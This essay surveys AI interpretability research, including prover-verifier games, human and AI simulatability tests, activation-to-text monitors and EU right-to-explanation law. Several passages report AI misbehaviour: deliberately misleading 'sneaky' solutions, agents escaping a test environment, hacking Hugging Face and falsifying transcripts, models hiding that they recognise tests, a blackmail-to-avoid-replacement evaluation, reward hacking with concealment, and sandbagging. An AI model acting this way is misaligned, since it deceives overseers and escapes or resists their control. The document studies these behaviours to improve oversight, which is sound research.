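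The sneaky solutions became more convincing. An early one, to a problem about lemonade, digressed into the seller's motives and family pressures. In a later one, about two flatmates buying paint, every step looked sensible, but the prover had divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the raters judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. But it solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They also report that people got worse at catching the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot with ten raters. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers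 suspect that practice or fatigue affected the result.

Nobody trained the prover on human judgements, so the improvement for people came entirely from making solutions easier for a small model to check. This gives some hope that machine checking and human reading can go together, though it probably depends on the checker. A small language model and a person with 45 seconds may both fail to follow a solution that skips steps or wanders. Lean's kernel can check 17 million lines, so a proof written only to satisfy it need not be readable. Consistent with this, training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to read, although the human ratings for that case also came from the flawed pilot.

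The raters also had a narrower task than understanding the model. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader check an answer, from an explanation of how the model reached that answer. A model could present a clear argument for an answer it had worked out in a different way.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. The solver learns only to get answers right. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and has to keep the same final answer. In this setup, the translation barely reduced accuracy. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover that Kim and Lee trained in roughly Kirchner's way.

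The models were small and fairly old, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution. They call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker test than requiring it to reflect the solver's reasoning. The answers matched 99.8% of the time. The translations looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee ran no experiments on people, so we don't know whether a person could check them more easily.

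### Predicting a model's answers

Researchers usually test explanations of the models themselves for simulatability, which is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. This comes close to testing whether the person can follow the explanation, since they must apply it to questions it doesn't cover.

Such tests are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search, of which 128 (0.7%) reported testing their explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search could only find studies that mentioned such tests in the title or abstract. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which involved users. But some of the 128 tests were very weak. Thirteen papers didn't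 give the number of participants, and many evaluations asked little more than whether people found the method explainable.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a more demanding test with 28 volunteers. Each saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

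| How the follow-up question differed | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | "Is this animal a good pet?", adding that it is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Changed a key word | A cheetah outrunning a car, then a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity | Whether all birds fly, then some birds | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | A visit by the king of France, then by a president | 36% | 40% |
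| Written by AI models | Various | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall score was two percentage points higher with the explanations, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' comments help explain the small gain. An explanation was useful when GPT-4 stated a criterion that it also applied to the new question. If the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, people had to guess. Sometimes a plausible detail misled them. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used this comparison to predict its answer about police officers.

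GPT-4 wrote these explanations of its own reasoning, and they may have been wrong, so the study doesn't show that people would gain as little from accurate ones. Other experiments have had better results. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw explanations of a model's predictions were later better at simulating it than people who saw only how uncertain it was. But they were no better at noticing when the model was wrong, which is especially important for someone deciding whether to trust it.

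The type of explanation matters too. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, such as a bank telling an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned 5,000 more. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports that people who received counterfactual explanations could be worse at predicting a model than people who received none, even though these explanations seem well suited to teaching how a model responds to changes. The suggested reason is that readers focus on the few features mentioned and overlook the rest. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found mixed results for counterfactuals and for other kinds of explanation.

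### AI readers in place of people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly let an AI model play the reader. Simulatability is then the difference between two scores:

(reader's accuracy with the explanation) − (reader's accuracy without it).

A program can compute this for thousands of explanations, but Hong and Roth's study gives one reason to doubt that this would let a machine check whether people can follow them. Weak AI readers gained about 30 percentage points from explanations and strong ones gained about 15, while people gained two. The AI averages cover more models and questions than the volunteers saw, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But even on the same questions, the AI reader's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

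In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated what AI readers do with the explanations they get. The models being explained sorted texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. The model had misclassified half of the test texts, so a reader who sorted every text correctly would match it only 50% of the time. On several datasets, AI readers that knew only the category names matched the model more than 70% of the time, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes without any information about the model.

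Adding explanations changed few of the AI readers' predictions, and the quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed words like "professor" and "faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The AI readers scored 71.2% with each. Poché and colleagues conclude that the readers mostly did the sorting themselves, but don't claim the explanations had no effect.

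One fix is to replace the category names with Class 0, Class 1 and so on, so that readers have to use the explanations. But Poché and colleagues tried a fake explanation that only revealed which profession each class stood for, and it beat every real method despite containing no information about how the model worked. ARC had to close much the same loophole in its matching sampling principle.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training an AI reader to approximate how useful explanations would be to people. The reader has the same architecture as the model it has to predict. Any network is perfectly interpretable to an exact copy of itself, and this reader is not far from one. It may well benefit from explanations that mean nothing to a person, or do without ones that a person needs.

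AI readers can still help weed out bad explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an AI reader gained more from plain template sentences than from versions that another model had rewritten to sound fluent, though someone comparing the two by eye might well have picked the fluent ones.

### Feeling sure

Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, traces this effect to work by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002, who called it the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate how well they understand how things work. In the original experiments, participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked.

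The illusion also affects explanations of AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that people consistently rated their own understanding lower after researchers asked them to apply what they had learned from an explanation. Some explanations seem especially likely to produce false confidence. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared how well people understood what an explanation stated with how well they judged matters it left open. When people found an explanation easy, they did well on the first and badly on the second. For example, a picture of which features mattered most was easy to understand, but people drew unsupported conclusions from it. A full description of the model's architecture was hard to understand, and people still didn't find it detailed enough.

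This weakens one of the main arguments for explanations people can follow, that a reader would notice what a specification or a proof leaves out. A simple explanation may instead stop people from looking for omissions. In Fleisher's husky classifier example, a simplified account did expose a fault, but the fault was in the part the account covered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Even researchers who study a network for months presumably face this risk.

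Readers' own reports are poor evidence that they can follow an explanation. To show that they can, researchers should have them predict what the model will do in new cases and count how often they are right. The test also needs to include cases where the model fails, since people can do well on ordinary cases and still miss its errors.

### Teaching experts what a machine has learned

All these experiments gave people very little time. Kirchner's raters had 45 seconds for each solution, and most of Hurley's participants finished within an hour. The explanations were also short. Each was a paragraph, a chart or a one-line formula, which is tiny compared with a full account of a frontier model. So we can't infer from poor results what specialists could learn in a year, or from good results that anyone could follow an explanation a million times as long. A better test of the most people can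 follow would give the best available readers something they badly want to learn.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported trying to teach four leading grandmasters some of what it had learned. They first searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that corresponded to concepts, meaning patterns that influenced its choice of moves. They kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

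Each grandmaster then solved chess puzzles chosen to illustrate one concept each. Next they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones, even though nobody had defined any of the concepts for them in words.

This is some of the best evidence that people can learn ideas new to them from a machine. It modestly supports the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of what drives a network's behaviour. The support is modest because there were only four players and no comparison group that studied other positions, so the players may partly have picked up AlphaZero's general style. The weaker program had also screened the concepts in advance. If AlphaZero uses ideas that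 no pupil can learn from examples, the screening would have removed them, and the experiment couldn't have revealed how many there were.

The grandmasters learned to use concepts they had no names for. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people and AI models need new words for such concepts, because existing words were made for human concepts. Their method adds a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, until the model responds to it in the intended way. One of their words controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. They suggest that a good word of this kind should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

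Both examples involve concepts people already had, so they show how one might give a model a word for a human idea. Giving people a word for a model's idea is harder. In later work with Oyvind Tafjord, the same researchers asked models to describe what the new words meant. Some of the descriptions were sensible, but the models also produced synonyms that looked unrelated to a human reader yet had the same effect in a prompt. A person could use such a word reliably without knowing what it meant. The experiments measured how the models responded to the words, but didn't test whether learning the words helped people predict the models.

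## How large models are interpreted in practice

The companies that build large language models still judge them mostly by their behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to check whether a model acts as its developers intend: giving it fixed sets of test tasks, watching it during training and real use, and having other AI agents try to provoke it into misbehaving. None of these requires looking inside the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test every situation a model might meet, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

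Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They used a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways of falsifying those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry found that METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning wasn't running, but OpenAI believes it would have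 raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Fully explaining how a network's parts work together has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour as it happens and tracing its causes.

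Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on such tools, but its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Britain's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers have a limited understanding of how well they work.

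### One number or a list of concepts

The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe, which looks for one concept in a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher runs the model on many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new text, a program multiplies its activations by these numbers and adds up the results. If the new activations are (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), the total is

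0.8 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.825,

which suggests cats. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) give only 0.08.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe like this needs little enough computation to run constantly, and its output is easy to act on. But it doesn't explain why the model is reward hacking, and people can build a probe only for a kind of misbehaviour they already suspect.

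Sparse autoencoders were supposed to remove the guesswork from interpreting models. They learn a long list of directions, called features, such that each activation is roughly the sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to infer what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it most. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the results had disappointed many people by 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different lists of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Using features to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

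### How activations become text

Anthropic's method of turning activations into text describes them more fully than a probe does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the method works.

The researchers run the model on a text and record its activations at one word, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They then prompt a second copy of the model, the verbalizer, to describe these numbers, which they insert into the prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages. A third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one under study. It produces a list of numbers from the passages, without access to the original text or activations.

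The score compares the reconstruction with a very lazy guess, the average activation over many texts. If h is the real activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average,

score = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), that the average is (0, 0) and that the reconstruction is (3, 2). The reconstruction's error is 0² + 2² = 4 and the lazy guess's error is 3² + 4² = 25, so the score is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the lazy guess scores 0.

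The copies of the model do badly at first because they have never been given an activation in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started with an easier task, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then stopped using the summaries and rewarded the verbalizer for writing descriptions that brought the reconstructor closer to the original activation, while training the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

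At a score of 0.7, the text misses 30% of the variation in the activations, and we can't tell from the score whether that 30% is important.

The score also doesn't depend on whether people can read the text. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores kept rising, because the reconstructor had learned to decode it. These explanations passed a machine's test but meant nothing to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by starting from readable summaries and penalising the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. To look for hidden codes in the finished system, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must have been in the ordinary meaning of the words. The quality of the writing still declined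 steadily during training, and the researchers think that much longer training would probably produce a private code.

### Easy to read and hard to verify

Unlike a long formal proof, these descriptions are easy for anyone to read but hard to check in detail. The score applies to the whole description and doesn't show which sentences are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check many descriptions against the text the interpreted model had been reading. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false statements was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even though the scores rose.

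The researchers found two clues that a statement is true. Deleting a true statement usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, though the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. True statements were also more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

The same clues may not work for the more valuable statements, which are about what the model is inferring or planning. The researchers had to test those statements indirectly.

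Researchers can test a description of a model's activations by editing it and checking how the model's output changes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the new line ended in a word like "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd. This shows that the description had captured something that affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, since adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse".

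A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have affected a step before the choice of a word. However, the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

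In the most convincing case, the evidence came from outside the model, and the descriptions only had to suggest where to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the user wrote the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a question with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

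### Suspecting a test

Developers particularly want to know whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each word, and had an AI grader look for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. They flagged a response if even one description showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

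The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the questions more realistic. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal signal for being in a test and fell when they weakened it.

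The method did worse on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It flagged fewer responses for suspicion of being tested than a program that read only what the model had written. The suspicion took up a small part of a long response, so 50 random words often missed it. More worryingly, the descriptions didn't mention it even at words right next to the written suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare situations, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

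They also point out that the verbalizer is itself a large network and could report its own inferences as the model's. It could also miss information in the activations that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model. The team that built the method ran these experiments, and tests by outsiders could find failures that the team didn't think to look for.

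The volume of text is another limit. The verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to describe a single token. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce up to five million tokens of description. Each description is easy to follow, but nobody is going to read them all, since that would take a person some 250 hours.

### Useful now, or fully understood

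Whether a method with these faults counts as progress depends on what interpretability is for. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works directly on particular safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems it ultimately wants to solve. One reason they gave, in a passage Henry quotes, was that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as agents working through long chains of thought in complicated environments.

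In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests as an influential example. Anthropic's researchers later used a simple version of the idea on Opus 4.6. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matching prompt that didn't, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it worked. This made the model less likely to treat a test as a test, and the researchers didn't need to know how it tells the two situations apart.

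An experiment on hidden motives shows how a method can be judged by its usefulness. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, including one that favored recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model and counted how often the agents discovered that it was knowingly exploiting these biases.

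Agents that could talk to the model and read text descriptions of its activations sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data. A typical agent would ask for a recipe, notice that it included chocolate, and find a description in which this was listed as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when the agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they usually found the invented study almost at once, and the text descriptions added nothing. The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

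A pragmatist can accept all of this. Developers should use a plain search if it works better, and the descriptions if those work better when nobody knows what to search for. The weak point is the step from the proxy task to the real one. The researchers could count successes because they knew the answer, but nobody will know the answer for a frontier model with a motive that nobody planted. Barez and colleagues list the faithfulness of such proxies as an open problem.

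In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on, and compares the task to debugging a program. Such understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might pass every safety test because it is harmless or because it recognises tests. More tests of the same kind won't show which is true, but an account of the mechanism would in principle. Gao also thinks the field has made steady progress, including OpenAI's work on sparse circuits.

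Critics of the ambitious goal reply that it is desirable but may be impossible. Some recent evidence makes it look more achievable. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, whom thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B serve one main function. Cammarata believes that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. thezvi considers the work important but the excitement about it excessive, partly because the 90% isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier studies.

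Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen for what activates them generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also used them to study "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead.

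If most neurons each have one function, people could interpret far more of a large model than they expected, but they would still have to explain how millions of these functions combine. This can be difficult even in a small network. People can recognise what some neurons do in a network from ARC's AlgZoo with only 432 weights, but no one has yet been able to use this to deduce the network's accuracy efficiently.

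Researchers who reverse-engineer models still outnumber pragmatists. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in the category that includes Nanda's team, and its page on *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for that field.

The two sides need people for different things. On the pragmatic view, someone has to choose the problem, decide what would count as solving it and act on the result. They may need to understand a warning from a probe but not the mechanism that set it off. For Gao, someone has to understand the mechanism itself, because the research is meant to produce that understanding. ARC wants explanations as complete as any Gao hopes for but, like the pragmatists, cares little about whether a person can follow the mechanism.

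### An AI that answers questions

An AI system could read a complicated explanation and tell people what they want to know. This already happens to some extent. In Anthropic's experiments, one Claude model checked descriptions, another investigated a model with a hidden motive, and a third graded the investigator's reports. People wrote the instructions and checked samples of the work.

In 2025, Been Kim, John Hewitt, Neel Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord proposed agentic interpretability, in which a model teaches a person about itself through conversation. The model works out what the person already knows and adapts its explanations accordingly. Kim and colleagues accept that this may be less complete than studying the network directly. They also accept that it is poorly suited to dangerous situations where the model might be deceptive, since it depends on the model trying to help.

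A person can learn from a conversation like this, as students learn from teachers. One test is whether they can afterwards predict what the model will do in a new case without asking again. If they can, they have understood something, wherever the explanation came from. Someone who has to go back to the AI with every new question is relying on its word. That is fine if the AI is reliable, but they need some way to tell whether its answers are right, and fluency is poor evidence of that. In the experiments on human readers, explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

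Researchers have reason to be wary of leading questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalizers to answer specific questions about activations, and rewording the questions changed their scores by as much as ten percentage points. When asked about a response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one verbalizer gave a confident but made-up account of choosing names that are easy to remember. The researchers give more weight to what a verbalizer mentions unprompted. If the descriptions keep mentioning Russian when nobody has asked about it, that is better evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

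Asking the model about itself is riskier still. It might lie, or it might reread the conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't reached when it answered. A verbalizer receives the activations from a single moment, so it has less to build a new conclusion from. The researchers speculate that the verbalizer may also be honest when the model isn't, because its training rewards it for recording what is in the activations.

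*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to check an AI's answers. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, plans to train an assistant on a very large number of experiments on one model. When someone asks a question, the assistant should turn it into a short computer program, find data that fit, and let the person run the program to check the answer.

In Steinhardt's example, someone asks when a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. The program has one AI model write 20 tasks of a given kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems. It runs the model under study on each task twice, once with the task labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another AI model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a positive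 result. The assistant searches for kinds of task that produce a positive result.

Steinhardt conjectures that people can express any well-defined question about oversight in a similar way. Training data would be plentiful, because running any program of this kind gives its correct output. Steinhardt writes that in that sense the data can never be "wrong".

The person doesn't have to trust the assistant's reasoning, only the program and its result. But a search for positive results will find some by chance. If chance alone moves each rating by about 2 points, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings will exceed 1.5 in the direction that suggests sandbagging about nine times in a thousand. An assistant that tested a thousand kinds of task would then find apparent sandbagging in about nine of them, even if the model never sandbags. Running the program again on new tasks would identify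 nearly all of these false results.

It is harder to tell whether the program tests for the right thing. A model that recognises the tasks as tests even without the label will do equally badly with and without it, so the program will find no gap. The rating also depends on how another AI assesses skill. The program is a specification, and people who read formal specifications often miss omissions. But it is short, and an auditor could test it on cases where it should raise an alarm.

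Experiments on twenty tasks, or even twenty million, show little about a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such failures from a formal explanation. An assistant might help here too, by putting parts of an enormous explanation into words and giving the checker a precise claim to test with each answer. People could then rely on the checker to test whether the claim was true, but unless they could read the claim themselves, they would have to trust the assistant that it meant the same as the plain-language answer.

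## Law: when an explanation is owed to a person

Whether a person must be able to follow an explanation can depend on what they need it for. A woman refused credit by a computer may want to argue that the refusal was a mistake. To do that, she needs to know what counted against her, and a certificate that the scoring system meets its specification won't tell her, however good the checker. Some definitions of interpretability refer to an audience without specifying who it is. For automated decisions about individuals, European Union law makes the audience the person affected.

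The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious consequences for someone. A company can make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, legislation allows them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22 gives the person the right to have a human step in, to give her side and to contest the result. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, and lawyers argued for years over whether people had a right to one.

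### Ten euros a month

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency only produced the score; the operator decided to refuse her. But the Court had held in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

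CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from saying more, and lost in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told CK nothing new. CK challenged that decision in a Viennese court, which appointed an expert to work out what explanation the agency owed her.

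The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. Anyone who could use a spreadsheet could then recompute the score, so the expert was in effect asking for a machine-checkable explanation.

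The information the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal listed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR required the agency to disclose, and whether CK had to be able to check that the disclosed information was accurate.

### Why the formula isn't enough

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The agency has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form. The Court ruled that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A billion-line explanation of a network would also fail, even if a checker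 had accepted every line. The Court added that a complicated process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

The judges based this result on the purpose of the explanation, so they didn't need a theory of understanding. CK has the right to give her view of the decision and to contest it, and she can't fully use those rights without understanding the reasons for it. Fleisher's moral argument, that people who lose a loan deserve to know why, supports much the same conclusion, but the Court's argument is harder to dispute because the law already grants the right to contest.

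As for what would be enough, the Court suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose, to take a made-up example, that an agency accepts anyone with at least 50 points and calculates

points = 40 + 2 × (years at current address) − 15 × (missed payments).

An applicant who has lived at her address for three years and missed one payment gets 31 points. The agency could tell her that she would have passed with five years at her address and no missed payments. This explanation is short, and she can dispute the facts or work to meet the conditions. A program can check it by running the formula once. In some experiments, explanations of this kind made people worse at predicting a model's other decisions, but this applicant only has to contest the decision about her.

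The Court didn't require that CK be able to verify the explanation herself. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it has to give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. An authority that holds the formula could also test the agency's short explanation against it. The Viennese court had this kind of check in mind when it asked about such an arrangement.

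### What the AI Act asks people to understand

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

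The Act also requires human oversight while a high-risk system is in use. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, developers must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

| Provision | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Applies from |
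|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Person affected by a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk system | Its capacities, its limitations and its output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

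None of these provisions requires anyone to understand a whole network. An overseer can know that a system often fails on dark photographs without knowing which neurons are responsible, and a proved limit on its error rate would be useful knowledge of that kind. Someone would still have to explain to the overseer what the limit covers, because people tended to approve faulty specifications in the experiments with robots playing capture the flag.

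*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay Article 14, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The article now applies from December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The timing of Article 86 is less clear. The amendment didn't postpone it, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to the listed uses until December 2027. A bank could argue that the right covers no systems until then. It could also point out that the Act will cover systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception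 and have until August 2030 to comply. For now, someone in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

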